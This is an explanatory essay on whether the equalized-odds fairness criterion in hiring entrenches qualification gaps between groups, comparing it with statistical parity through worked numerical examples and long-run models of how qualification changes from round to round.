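# Whether equalized odds in hiring entrenches existing gaps in qualification

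## What equalized odds and statistical parity require of a hiring rule

Equalized odds is a fairness condition that, in hiring, requires qualified applicants to have the same chance of an offer whichever group they belong to, and requires the same among unqualified applicants. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gave the condition its present name and proposed it as a replacement for statistical parity, the simpler requirement that every group receive offers at the same rate.

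A group in which few people are qualified can still receive few offers under equalized odds. Critics argue that this keeps the group behind, because job offers affect who later becomes qualified, both by giving people experience and by giving others a reason to train. The strength of this criticism depends on which effect is larger. Statistical parity often closes a gap faster when people gain skill mainly on the job, but equalized odds can do better when they gain it mainly by training to get hired.

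### An employer, two groups and a score

An employer receives applications from two groups, A and B. Each applicant is either qualified, meaning able to do the job well, or unqualified. The employer cannot tell which when deciding whom to hire, and sees only an imperfect signal, such as a test score, a résumé or an interview. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn 2022) uses the example of a test marked from 0 to 100, where the employer hires everyone who scores at or above a cut-off. The cut-off may differ between the groups.

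Any cut-off produces two kinds of mistake. Some qualified people score below it and don't get the job, and some unqualified people score above it and do. Lowering the cut-off reduces the first kind of mistake and increases the second.

The unconstrained rule is the one an employer would pick to maximize its own return. Suppose a good hire earns the firm b and a bad one costs it c. Hiring then pays whenever the applicant's chance of being qualified is at least c/(b + c), which Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) call the break-even point in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. If a good hire earns twice what a bad one costs, the employer hires anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of being qualified. The unconstrained rule can set different test-score cut-offs for A and B, because the same score may go with different chances of being qualified in the two groups.

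Four rates describe how any rule has treated a group. The qualification rate, written α, is the share of the group's applicants who are qualified. The selection rate is the share who get an offer. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of *qualified* applicants who get an offer, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of *unqualified* applicants who get one. Here they are for an invented employer with 60 jobs to fill:

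| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Offers to qualified applicants | 27 | 6 |
| Offers to unqualified applicants | 3 | 24 |
| Qualification rate (α) | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 27 of 50 = 54% | 6 of 20 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 3 of 50 = 6% | 24 of 80 = 30% |

The true positive rate is calculated only among qualified applicants and the false positive rate only among unqualified ones, so neither depends on how many of each a group contains. Most of the dispute over equalized odds starts from this fact.

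### The conditions in words and symbols

Y = 1 means an applicant is qualified, Y = 0 means the applicant is unqualified, D = 1 means the applicant gets an offer, and G is the applicant's group. P(D = 1 | G = A) is then the probability that an applicant from group A gets an offer.

- Statistical parity: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). The selection rate is the same in both groups. Many authors call this demographic parity.
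- Equal opportunity: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). The TPR is the same in both groups, and the FPR may differ.
- Equalized odds: P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for both y = 1 and y = 0. The TPR and the FPR are each the same in both groups.

The employer in the table meets statistical parity exactly and fails the other two conditions. The four-fifths rule in American employment practice is related to parity, but it compares selection rates as a ratio and allows some difference.

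An employer can reach parity by hiring the same top-scoring fraction of each group. Equal opportunity also needs only one cut-off per group, placed so that the same share of each group's qualified applicants clears it. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must match across groups. Each cut-off gives a group one pair of these rates, and the pairs from all possible cut-offs form the group's ROC curve. With one cut-off per group, the employer needs a point that lies on both groups' curves. If the test predicts less well in one group, the curves may not meet at any useful point. Hardt and colleagues show that the employer can then set two cut-offs for a group, accept everyone above the upper one, reject everyone below the lower one, and use a weighted lottery for those in between. The employer is still limited to pairs of rates it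 can achieve in every group, including the group it predicts worst.

None of these ideas was new in 2016. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces them to research on educational and employment tests that followed the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Darlington stated a version of parity in passing in 1971, Cole defined fairness as equal true positive rates in 1973, and Petersen and Novick considered what is now called equalized odds in 1976. Petersen and Novick thought that such group criteria could end up legitimizing the discrimination they were supposed to correct, and preferred that the selector maximize expected utility, counting the reduction of disadvantage as part of that utility. Work on formal criteria largely stopped soon afterwards, so researchers in that field mostly did not examine how such criteria affect disadvantage over time.

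### The case against parity

One of Hardt and colleagues' two objections to statistical parity is that a rule can satisfy it by hiring qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. The hypothetical employer above nearly does this. It selects carefully from group A, where nine in ten of its hires can do the job. In group B, it does no better than random selection. Only 20 percent of that group is qualified, so 30 random picks would yield, on average, the 6 qualified and 24 unqualified hires in the table. Statistical parity doesn't capture this difference because it compares only the share of each group that is hired.

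This complaint builds on *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which describes a malicious version in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that their failure will later justify discriminating against the group. The paper also reports a milder practice, in which firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that even without malice, a company that has mostly hired from one group will understand that group better and choose worse in the other, even while it hires at equal rates. The second group then builds up a poor track record. The early case against parity therefore already included the worry that parity would probably harm the disadvantaged group in later rounds of hiring.

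Parity can also disadvantage qualified people even when everyone selected is qualified. Google's *Fairness*, a module of a machine-learning course, describes a university that admits 16 of 80 majority applicants and 4 of 20 minority applicants, all of them qualified. The admission rate is 20 percent for each group. But 35 of the majority applicants and 15 of the minority applicants are qualified, so a qualified majority applicant has a 46 percent chance of admission and a qualified minority applicant has a 27 percent chance. The minority applicant's chance is lower because a larger share of the minority group is qualified, but both groups are admitted at the same rate.

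The other complaint about parity is that it can rule out a perfect predictor. An employer who could tell without error who is qualified, and hired exactly those people, would make 50 offers in group A and 20 in group B from the applicants in the table. These offers would violate parity, but they would satisfy equalized odds, because the TPR would be 100 percent and the FPR zero in both groups. To restore parity, the employer would have to reject people it knew were qualified or hire people it knew were not. Hardt and colleagues thought it odd to call such a predictor discriminatory, since its decisions match the actual outcomes. They wanted a criterion that becomes easier to meet as prediction improves.

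They also argued that equalized odds gives employers a reason to improve their predictions. An unconstrained employer that predicts poorly for one group has little reason to improve, particularly if the group is small, and the group's qualified members lose out. Under equalized odds, poor prediction for any group limits how well the employer can select from every group. The employer therefore has a reason to find better tests, which it is in a position to do and applicants are not.

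Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate what each rule would cost a lender that profits only from borrowers with at least an 82 percent chance of avoiding default. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8 percent, equalized odds 80.2 percent and statistical parity 69.8 percent. Under the single cut-off, black borrowers who would not have defaulted had a much harder time getting a loan than others who would not have defaulted. Under statistical parity, they had an easier time. These figures depend on one credit score and one set of assumed costs, and an employer's could be quite different. They do show that equalized odds can also be expensive, since in this case it lost more than twice as much profit as equal opportunity.

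The argument depends heavily on how qualification is measured. Hardt and colleagues say that the measured outcome may be unreliable or biased, and that passing their test proves nothing conclusive about fairness. The problem is worse in hiring because an employer sees how the people it hired perform but seldom learns how the people it rejected would have done. Both TPR and FPR count the rejected in their denominators, so checking equalized odds requires estimating those unobserved outcomes, while anyone with a list of applicants and offers can check statistical parity.

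### One round at a time

All three conditions apply to a single round of decisions. Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious" because it depends only on the joint statistics of outcome, group and decision. They prove that two quite different causal histories can produce identical statistics, so no test of this type can distinguish them. In hiring, group B might have a low qualification rate because employers shut its members out of training jobs for decades, or for some unrelated reason. If the statistics are the same in both cases, the test gives the same result.

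The standard theory also leaves out the next round of hiring, because it represents applicants as a fixed probability distribution. Barocas and colleagues say this relies on a major assumption, that the decision-maker's actions cannot change the outcome being predicted. Surveys have often made the same assumption. For example, *Machine learning fairness notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) limits its advice on choosing a criterion to one-off decisions that do not affect outcomes. According to Patty and Penn, research on algorithmic fairness typically takes people's skills as given, while many economic models of statistical discrimination treat skill as an investment that people make based on how they expect employers to respond.

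Neither equalized odds nor statistical parity includes the following year's qualification rate, α, in its definition. An employer could therefore satisfy either one every year whether group B's qualification rate rose or fell.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes "qualification parity", meaning equal qualification rates, from equal opportunity. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) defines group fairness separately for the short term and the long term. Valdrighi and colleagues ask when a decision-maker would have done better to choose a fairer rule than the one that looked best on existing data. In one version of their answer, based on a lending model, a sufficiently fair rule also reduces the decision-maker's later losses if two conditions hold. Accepting a break-even applicant from the disadvantaged group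 must leave them a better prospect for the decision-maker than rejecting them would, and the fairness condition must never lower any group's acceptance rate. The trade-off between fairness and the decision-maker's losses can therefore exist in the first round and disappear by the second.

### What it means to entrench a gap

People who say that equalized odds entrenches inequality may be making any of three claims.

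The weakest form of entrenchment is that group B keeps receiving offers at a lower rate than group A. Statistical parity does better than equalized odds on this measure by definition, because it requires equal offer rates in every round, but equal offer rates don't show whether group B is catching up in skill.

A stronger claim is that the gap in qualification, the difference between the two groups' α, persists. In the table this gap is 30 percentage points. It could stay there even if offers were equal every year, for instance if workers learned nothing on the job and nobody trained to get hired.

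The strongest claim is that the gap in qualification widens, from 30 points to 35, say, and then further.

"Entrench" is most useful when it describes a rule that stops the qualification gap, measured by α, from closing or makes it grow. The claim also needs to name the alternative rule. Suppose that after one round the 30-point gap would be 28 points under the unconstrained rule, 24 under equalized odds and 15 under parity. Equalized odds narrows the gap more than the unconstrained rule does, but leaves group B further behind than parity would. Now suppose the gap would grow to 33 points under equalized odds and 36 under parity. A critic who looked only at the trend would blame equalized odds for the increase, although the gap would have grown more under parity.

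A rule that does better after one round may do worse at equilibrium, the state in which qualification rates and the hiring rule no longer change from round to round, so the timing of the comparison matters too. The gap should be read alongside both groups' qualification rates, because it can also close when group A's rate falls.

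## How equal error rates can leave a group with few offers

The usual case against equalized odds starts from one round of hiring in which very few members of one group are qualified. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for 30 jobs, and 58 applicants in group A are qualified but only 2 in group B. An employer that hires only qualified applicants can satisfy equalized odds by making offers to half of them in each group. Group A then gets 29 jobs and group B gets 1. Both groups have a true positive rate of 50 percent and a false positive rate of zero.

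Statistical parity would give each group 15 jobs. Group B has only 2 qualified applicants, so at least 13 of its 15 hires would be unqualified, which may hurt the group as well as the employer. Defenders of equalized odds cite those hires as a reason to reject parity. Critics reply that equalized odds gives Group B only 1 of the 30 jobs, which leaves the group little chance of having more than 2 qualified applicants next time.

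### The gap in offers

The split follows from how the rates fit together. Qualified applicants make up a share α of a group and get offers at a rate equal to the TPR. Unqualified applicants make up the remaining 1 − α and get offers at a rate equal to the FPR. Adding the two gives the group's selection rate:

selection rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The right-hand side can also be written as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α. Under equalized odds, the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so subtracting group B's selection rate from group A's cancels the first term and leaves:

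gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × (α_A − α_B)

In the example this is (0.5 − 0) × (0.58 − 0.02) = 0.28, the difference between 29 percent and 1 percent.

McNamara (2019) proved this formula in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*. McNamara also showed that if an employer does better than chance but makes some mistakes, the gap in offers is smaller than the gap in qualification but doesn't disappear, because TPR − FPR lies between 0 and 1. When qualification rates differ, an employer can satisfy both equalized odds and statistical parity only if the TPR equals the FPR, which means that qualified people have no better chance of an offer than unqualified people.

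Suppose, in a less extreme case, that half of group A and a tenth of group B are qualified, and that the employer has a TPR of 80 percent and an FPR of 10 percent in both groups. The selection rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 45 percent in group A and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 17 percent in group B. The gap in offers is 28 points, compared with a 40-point gap in qualification. The table shows how much the employer's mistakes matter by keeping the TPR at 80 percent and changing only the FPR.

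| FPR in both groups | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | Gap in offers | Share of B's hires who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 8% | 32 points | 100% |
| 10% | 45% | 17% | 28 points | 47% |
| 30% | 55% | 35% | 20 points | 23% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 10% |

A higher FPR narrows the gap in offers because group B has more unqualified applicants for the employer to accept by mistake. Each extra point of FPR adds 0.9 offers per 100 applicants in group B but only 0.5 in group A. All of these extra offers go to unqualified people, so as the gap narrows, a growing majority of group B's hires can't do the job well.

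McNamara observes that under equalized odds, a more accurate test widens the gap in offers between the groups until, with perfect decisions, it equals the gap in qualification. This complicates Hardt and colleagues' hope that equalized odds would push employers to find better tests. Better tests would help qualified people in both groups, but they would also reduce group B's share of the jobs.

Employers with a fixed number of jobs can't raise the false positive rate without lowering the true positive rate. In *Paradoxes in Fair Machine Learning* (2019), Gölz, Kahng and Procaccia prove that equalized odds can always be met under this kind of limit, because the decision-maker can give everyone the same chance. With 30 jobs and 200 applicants, a lottery gives each person a 15 percent chance and each group about 15 jobs. On average, only 9 of the 30 people hired would be qualified.

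The 29-to-1 split is at the opposite extreme, giving group B the fewest jobs possible when all 30 are filled under equalized odds. It requires an employer that never mistakes an unqualified applicant for a qualified one. An employer with an ordinary test might instead make offers to 36 percent of qualified applicants and 6 percent of unqualified ones. That also fills 30 jobs, with an average of 23.4 going to group A and 6.6 to group B. The standard example therefore exaggerates how few offers equalized odds would give group B in practice, although nearly six of group B's 6.6 hires would be unqualified.

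Employers are also unlikely to match the rates exactly, and McNamara gives a range for the gap when they don't. If each group's TPR and FPR may differ by up to 10 percent from the overall rates, the 28-point gap in the earlier example could be from about 22 to 34 points.

Equalized odds requires equal acceptance rates for unqualified applicants as well as qualified ones, which can affect the gap in offers between groups. Google's machine-learning glossary describes a university with 100 applicants from each of two nations. In the first nation, schools teach mathematics well and 90 percent of applicants are qualified. In the second, schools don't teach it at all and 10 percent are qualified. If the university admits half of the qualified applicants and a fifth of the unqualified ones from each nation, it admits 47 percent of the first nation's applicants and 23 percent of the second's. In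 a companion example, the university satisfies only equal opportunity. It still admits half of the qualified applicants from each nation, but 30 percent of the unqualified applicants from the first and 10 percent from the second. The overall admission rates are then 48 and 14 percent, so the gap grows from 24 points to 34.

Under equalized odds, the group with the higher qualification rate gets more offers per applicant, whether or not it is the larger or historically richer group. In Google's other admissions example, a larger share of the minority is qualified. If the university admits 40 percent of the qualified applicants in each group, and nobody else, it admits 30 percent of the minority and 17.5 percent of the majority.

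### From fewer offers to a lasting gap

A gap in offers is not yet a lasting gap in qualification. To get from one to the other, critics rely on three premises:

- Offers follow present qualification.
- Offers raise later qualification in the group that receives them.
- Nothing else closes the gap.

Suppose that, in the example with 58 and 2 qualified applicants, a tenth of each group's qualified people lose their skills or retire before the next round. Suppose also that every five offers to a group add one qualified person to its next 100 applicants. Under equalized odds, group A loses 5.8 qualified people and gains 5.8 from its 29 offers, while group B loses 0.2 and gains 0.2 from its single offer. The gap stays at 56 points as long as these conditions last. Under parity, each group gains 3 from its 15 offers, so group A falls to 55.2, group B rises to 4.8, and the gap shrinks to 50.4 points.

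Under equalized odds, the group with the smaller share of currently qualified applicants receives offers at a lower rate, as long as the employer selects better than at random. This premise follows from arithmetic. The other two premises are claims about how people acquire skills, and they may hold in some occupations but not in others.

#### Whether offers raise later qualification

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) discusses formal equality of opportunity, which requires a selection process to judge people only on relevant qualifications and to be equally accurate for different social groups. Equalized odds resembles this principle. The paper's objection is that a contest to become a warrior can meet the principle and still favor the children of warriors, who are better prepared.

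The same paper gives an example within a career, in which an investment bank discriminates against women early on and men gain the experience that women miss. After some years, the difference in qualifications appears to explain why men do better, and the original discrimination is no longer visible. An employer that started using equalized odds at that point would treat equally experienced men and women alike, but most of the experienced applicants would be men.

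*Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, extends the point across generations. Children usually belong to the same racial group as their parents, so when a family unfairly loses resources and opportunities, its children have less chance to develop their abilities, even before anyone discriminates against them. The chapter connects this to compounding injustice, in which a decision-maker treats people worse because of the effects of an earlier wrong.

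These mechanisms are plausible, but describing them doesn't establish how large they are, or that an additional job offer would reverse them. *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (2018) presents a coherent model without them, in which college doesn't change students' ability but gives them grades that employers can use to estimate it. A place at college can still help a student get a job. If job offers likewise left people's qualifications unchanged, the choice between equalized odds and parity would not affect the next round's qualification rates. With the invented numbers above, group A would have 52.2 qualified applicants and group B 1.8 under either rule.

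Who receives the offers also matters. In the 58-and-2 example, equalized odds gives jobs only to people who are already qualified. Such a job can keep a person's skills from fading or help that person's children and neighbors qualify, but it can't make an unqualified hire qualified. Parity gives group B at least 13 hires who could become qualified on the job. Critics who assume that every offer has the same effect on later qualification overlook this difference. It could strengthen their case if unqualified hires learn quickly and weaken it if most of them fail.

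#### Whether anything else closes the gap

The claim that a gap won't close by itself seems obvious when the gap is pictured as a race. *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* (Foulds and Pan, 2020) quotes a paraphrase of a speech that President Lyndon Johnson gave at Howard University in 1965. Two people run a hundred-yard dash, one of them with shackled legs. When the judges stop the race, the shackled runner has covered 10 yards and the other 50. If the judges remove the shackles and let the race go on, that runner is still 40 yards behind.

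The runner stays 40 yards behind only if both run at the same speed from then on. In hiring, the group that is behind might catch up through schools, public training or other employers, or it might fall further back because the leading group keeps getting more of the jobs that build skill.

American test scores provide some evidence that gaps can narrow. According to the encyclopedia article *Equality of Opportunity*, the gap in basic skills between Black and white students narrowed considerably from the 1970s, but by about 2000 it had perhaps stopped narrowing and on some tests was possibly widening again. Black students who started school between the late 1960s and late 1970s gained the most, particularly in the South. These children had not yet applied for jobs, so job offers to them cannot explain their scores, though offers to their parents might have helped. Test scores are also at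 best a rough guide to who can do a particular job.

Theoretical work is divided too. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, show that unequal group outcomes may be impossible to change even when employers treat similar individuals similarly. In their model, the groups start with different access to resources, and unequal outcomes then reinforce themselves through group reputation. That supports the critics, although the model's fairness condition is similar treatment of similar individuals, not equalized odds. But *Unintended Selection* (2021) notes that lasting gaps under group-blind rules had been hard to explain in earlier models without assuming some structural imbalance between the groups. A critic who relies on such a model should say what the imbalance is, since removing it might do more than changing the hiring rule.

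In *Early-Career Discrimination*, Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2023) model how a small amount of discrimination at the start of a career affects groups that are initially equally productive. The disadvantage grows into a large difference in lifetime earnings if employers learn about workers mainly from their failures, but corrects itself if they learn mainly from successes. The model covers earnings, not who becomes qualified, but it gives reason to doubt that an early disadvantage must persist.

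People also disagree about who should close the gap. *Relative notions of fairness* contrasts a broad view of equal opportunity, in which governments equalize schooling and other institutions throughout people's lives, with a middle view, in which employers and universities make some allowance for past injustice when they select people. A society that achieved the broad view's aims would have little need for a hiring rule that closes gaps, but elsewhere an employer can't assume that someone else will close them.

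Even if something else narrows the gap, part of the critics' argument still holds. In the invented example, a public training program that qualifies 5 percent of each group's unqualified people between rounds would help group B more, because group B has more people to train. Under equalized odds, group A would then have 60.1 qualified applicants and group B 6.9, so the gap would narrow from 56 points to 53.2. Under parity, it would narrow to 47.6. Equalized odds would no longer keep group B permanently behind, but the gap would still close more slowly than under parity. This comparison assumes that the training program works equally well under both rules. If people decide whether to train based on how much it would improve their chance of a job, the hiring rule will affect how many of them do.

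## When being hired makes the next generation more likely to qualify

Suppose the critics' second premise is true, and people who get job offers, or their children, become more likely to be qualified later. If offers help only the people who get them and their families, and both groups respond to offers in the same way, the gap eventually closes under equalized odds, even if one group starts with few offers. The gap can last only if something else is also true, such as that hiring some people helps the rest of their group.

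### Four chances of qualifying

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, describe the effect of an offer with four transition probabilities. Each is a person's chance of being qualified in the next round. The first digit shows whether the person is qualified now (1) or not (0), and the second shows whether the employer accepted (1) or rejected (0) the person. The values here are invented:

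| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified now | T11 = 0.9 | T10 = 0.6 |
| Unqualified now | T01 = 0.4 | T00 = 0.2 |

A round can be a year in someone's career or a generation. If it is a generation, T11 is the chance that the child of a qualified parent who got an offer will also qualify. Each number combines many influences. Zhang and colleagues mention how willing people are to make an effort, what they give up to make it, and how much their community supports them.

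Among a group's qualified people, a share equal to the TPR gets offers and the rest do not. The share of them who will be qualified in the next round is therefore:

g1 = T10 + TPR × (T11 − T10)

The same reasoning for unqualified people, using the FPR, gives:

g0 = T00 + FPR × (T01 − T00)

The group's next qualification rate combines the two:

next α = α × g1 + (1 − α) × g0

### Why the gap closes when both groups have the same transitions

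Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR. If they also have the same four transition probabilities, they have the same g1 and g0. Subtracting group B's next qualification rate from group A's then leaves:

next gap = (g1 − g0) × present gap

In the earlier groups, 58 and 2 percent are qualified. With a TPR of 50 percent, an FPR of zero and the probabilities above, g1 is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 and g0 is 0.2. The gap in qualification therefore shrinks each round to 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55, or 55 percent, of its previous size.

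| Round | Qualified, A | Qualified, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.0% | 2.0% | 56.0 points |
| 1 | 51.9% | 21.1% | 30.8 points |
| 2 | 48.5% | 31.6% | 16.9 points |
| 3 | 46.7% | 37.4% | 9.3 points |

The qualified share of both groups approaches 44 percent. Group B gets only 1 of the 30 offers in the first round, but its qualified share still rises 19 percentage points because a fifth of its many unqualified members qualify without an offer. Group A's share falls because a quarter of its qualified members don't stay qualified.

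If these numbers describe generations, family background matters a great deal, since a qualified parent's child has a 75 percent chance of qualifying and an unqualified parent's child has a 20 percent chance. But these chances are the same in both groups, so only part of the gap between the groups carries over to the next generation. Advantage passed on within families is therefore not enough to keep a gap open forever. The gap would stay the same size only if g1 − g0 were 1, meaning that every qualified parent's child qualified and no unqualified parent's child did.

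With these four probabilities, g1 − g0 can't exceed 0.7, whatever the TPR and FPR are. The gap would therefore keep shrinking even if the employer moved its cut-off every year, provided that both groups had the same rates each time. Raab and Liu ran a model of this kind in an appendix to *Unintended Selection*, with different numbers but the same transitions for both groups, and also concluded that the gap cannot persist.

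The table shows how many rounds a 56-point gap takes to shrink at different values of g1 − g0.

| g1 − g0 | Rounds until the gap has at least halved | Rounds until it is below 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 19 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 39 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 79 |

If a round is a year, 19 rounds is less than half a career. If a round is a generation of 25 years, even the 7 rounds in the fastest case take 175 years. A critic could reasonably call a gap that lasts that long entrenched, especially if another rule would close it sooner.

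Real gaps sometimes close faster. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, cite census figures on Americans aged 25 and over. In 1967, 13 percent of men and 8 percent of women had a bachelor's degree. By 2015 the figures were 32 and 33 percent. One reported reason is Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education. The example doesn't isolate the effect of any selection rule. Men and women also grow up in the same families, unlike most racial or class groups.

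The hiring rule controls only part of the speed. In the worked example, 0.40 of the 0.55 comes from T10 − T00, the advantage that qualified people keep over unqualified people when neither gets an offer. Hiring by lottery would leave that part unchanged, but schools or training programs that raised T00 would reduce it.

#### How parity compares

Parity closes this gap faster than equalized odds. Suppose the employer has exactly 30 jobs in every round and never mistakes an unqualified applicant for a qualified one. Under equalized odds, the gap is 30.8 points after one round and 8.3 after three. Under parity, with 15 jobs for each group, it is 23.7 points after one round and 3.8 after three. Both rules eventually bring both groups to about 41 percent, so the choice between them affects only how long group B stays behind.

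Parity narrows the gap faster than equalized odds, but it leaves fewer people qualified overall after the first round. Group B ends up 2.9 points higher than it would under equalized odds, and group A 4.2 points lower. The total is lower because parity moves 13 offers from qualified to unqualified people, and an offer adds 0.3 to a qualified person's chance of being qualified next time but only 0.2 to an unqualified person's. If unqualified hires learned more from a job than qualified hires did, parity would raise the total.

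Equal opportunity doesn't guarantee that the gap will close, because it allows the false positive rate, and therefore g0, to differ between groups. Suppose the employer accepts half of the qualified applicants in each group, but 30 percent of unqualified applicants in group A and 10 percent in group B. With the same four transition probabilities, the groups settle at about 51 and 47 percent qualified.

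Zhang and colleagues tested parity and equal opportunity, but not equalized odds, in simulations that combined real American credit scores with invented transitions. When black and white borrowers had the same transitions, parity generally led to equal repayment rates. Equal opportunity made the groups less equal in some cases where few borrowers who could repay stayed able to after being rejected. The groups' credit scores were distributed differently, so the result also reflects differences in what the lender could see.

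All of this assumes that the same experience has the same effect in both groups. If a rejection does more damage in group B, for example, the two groups no longer share g1 and g0.

### When a group's success affects each member

The previous section's example, in which the groups stayed at 58 and 2 qualified applicants under equalized odds, seems to contradict the result above because it included a spillover, an effect of some members' success on members who did not get an offer. Each qualified person who got an offer accounted for 1.1 qualified people in the next round, 0.9 by staying qualified and 0.2 because every five offers added one more. One person's chance of being qualified can't be more than 1, so some of the new qualified people must have been other members of the group.

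Children may train for a job because they know adults who do it, and employed neighbors can pass on news of vacancies. A group with higher earnings may also have better schools. Because of these spillovers, a person's transition probabilities depend on how the rest of their group is doing, so two people from different groups can have different prospects even with the same qualifications and the same offers.

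Suppose we change the worked example so that T00 is still 0.2 in a group where at least 30 percent of people are qualified, but only 0.05 in a group below that level, because unqualified people there know few others who could show them how to qualify. The other three probabilities stay the same. With a TPR of 50 percent and an FPR of zero in both groups, group A still settles at 44 percent qualified, but group B now settles at 17 percent. The same rules apply to both groups and the employer treats them identically, so they reach different equilibria only because they started on different sides of the 30 percent line.

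Whether parity would help group B across the line depends on the number of jobs. Here are the qualification rates at which the groups settle if the employer fills a fixed number of jobs and again never mistakes an unqualified applicant for a qualified one:

| Jobs per round | Equalized odds | Statistical parity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | A 44%, B 17% | A 41%, B 21% |
| 60 | A 54%, B 23% | A 48%, B 48% |

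With 30 jobs, parity narrows the gap but can't close it. With 60 jobs, it lifts group B above 30 percent in the fifth round, after which more of the group's unqualified members start to qualify without an offer and the gap disappears. Equalized odds keeps group B below 30 percent in both cases. The critics' argument is most persuasive here, but it depends on the tipping point, which I set at 30 percent for this example.

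 Real tipping points are hard to locate, and a group may not have one.

Bowles, Loury and Sethi (2014) study the same mechanism without a hiring rule in *Group Inequality*. They model how segregated social networks and peer effects influence people's decisions to acquire skills. They find conditions under which inequality between groups persists, and a negligible initial difference can grow, even though the groups have equal ability and access to credit and employers don't discriminate. More social integration can make the unequal state unstable, which suggests that changing who people know may sometimes reduce inequality when changing the hiring rule cannot.

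Some real-world evidence suggests that contacts matter. In *Social capital II*, Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022) used Facebook data to study friendships between richer and poorer people, and reported that low levels of contact across class lines are associated with lower rates of upward income mobility. This association doesn't show how much one group member's job offer helps another member qualify, and the critics' argument depends on the size of that effect.

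Even a small spillover may be enough to entrench a gap. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models scarce college places that give the people who get them a high chance of moving up. When the groups have equal advantages, chance pushes them apart for a while, but they reach parity on average in the long run. When one group has even a very small advantage from its members' ties to each other, the groups can stay apart permanently.

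Spillovers can also affect who applies. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) describes a simulated lender that equalizes true positive rates. Once the rates are equal, the gap in wealth growth reopens, and the disadvantaged group's welfare eventually declines as fewer of its members apply for loans. The simulation measures wealth, and equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, but the same thing could happen in hiring if people stopped applying for jobs that few of their friends held.

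### Imitation within separate groups

*Unintended Selection* makes the clearest case against equalized odds. In Raab and Liu's model, the groups differ only in size and in how many of their members start out qualified. People decide whether to become qualified by copying others in their own group, and are more likely to copy a choice that is common and seems successful. If many of their neighbors get loans or jobs and do well without being qualified, qualifying looks like a waste of effort.

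The model uses the replicator equation, a standard formula for how strategies spread through a population. Write W1 for the average payoff of qualified people and W0 for that of unqualified people, counting both those the employer accepts and those it rejects. The equation can then be put in terms of odds, the number of qualified people for each unqualified person:

next odds = present odds × (W1 / W0)

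Under equalized odds, W1 and W0 are the same in both groups, so the odds of being qualified rise or fall in the same proportion in each. Suppose qualified people do one and a half times as well as unqualified people for one round. Group A goes from 58 to 67 percent qualified, but group B only from 2 to 3 percent, because almost nobody in group B has a qualified neighbor to copy. The gap grows from 56 to 64 points.

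As the qualified share of the whole population rises, the employer lowers its cut-off and hires more unqualified people. The process stops when qualified and unqualified people do equally well. This equilibrium depends only on the overall share. If it occurs at 30 percent and the two groups are the same size, it can hold with 58 percent of one group and 2 percent of the other qualified, or with 30 percent of each.

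Raab and Liu compared several rules, partly by proof and partly by simulation with two groups of equal size:

| Rule | Cut-offs | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | The same for both groups | Persists |
| Statistical parity | Lower for the group that is behind | Persists |
| Unconstrained rule | Whatever earns the employer most in each group | Closes |
| Feedback control | Adjusted slightly by group, according to the size of the gap | Closes |

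Under parity, the simulation ended in what the economists Coate and Loury called a "patronizing equilibrium", in which the employer accepts many members of one group although few are qualified. The unconstrained rule closes the gap because the employer sets a higher cut-off for the group with fewer qualified members. Fewer unqualified people in that group are then accepted, so others do better by copying those who qualify. Feedback control also works by raising the cut-off for the group that is behind and lowering it for the group ahead. Raab and Liu point out that an employer could combine this with a lower cut-off for everyone, so that nobody is rejected who would have been accepted under the single cut-off. A small, temporary reduction for everyone has no lasting effect by itself, because the groups return to their earlier qualification rates when it ends.

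In this model, equalized odds entrenches the gap compared with the unconstrained rule. This result gives little support to critics who want parity instead, because parity also fails and the rules that succeed are initially stricter with the disadvantaged group.

For a gap to last in the model, unqualified people who get hired must also do better, on balance, than qualified people who get hired. Otherwise, either everyone eventually becomes qualified or no one does, and the gap disappears. In the main simulation, the payoff is 5.5 for an unqualified person the employer accepts and 1.0 for a qualified one. An unqualified hire might well come out ahead if both earn the same wage and only the qualified one paid for training. The assumption is much less plausible in jobs where employers soon notice and dismiss people who can't do the work.

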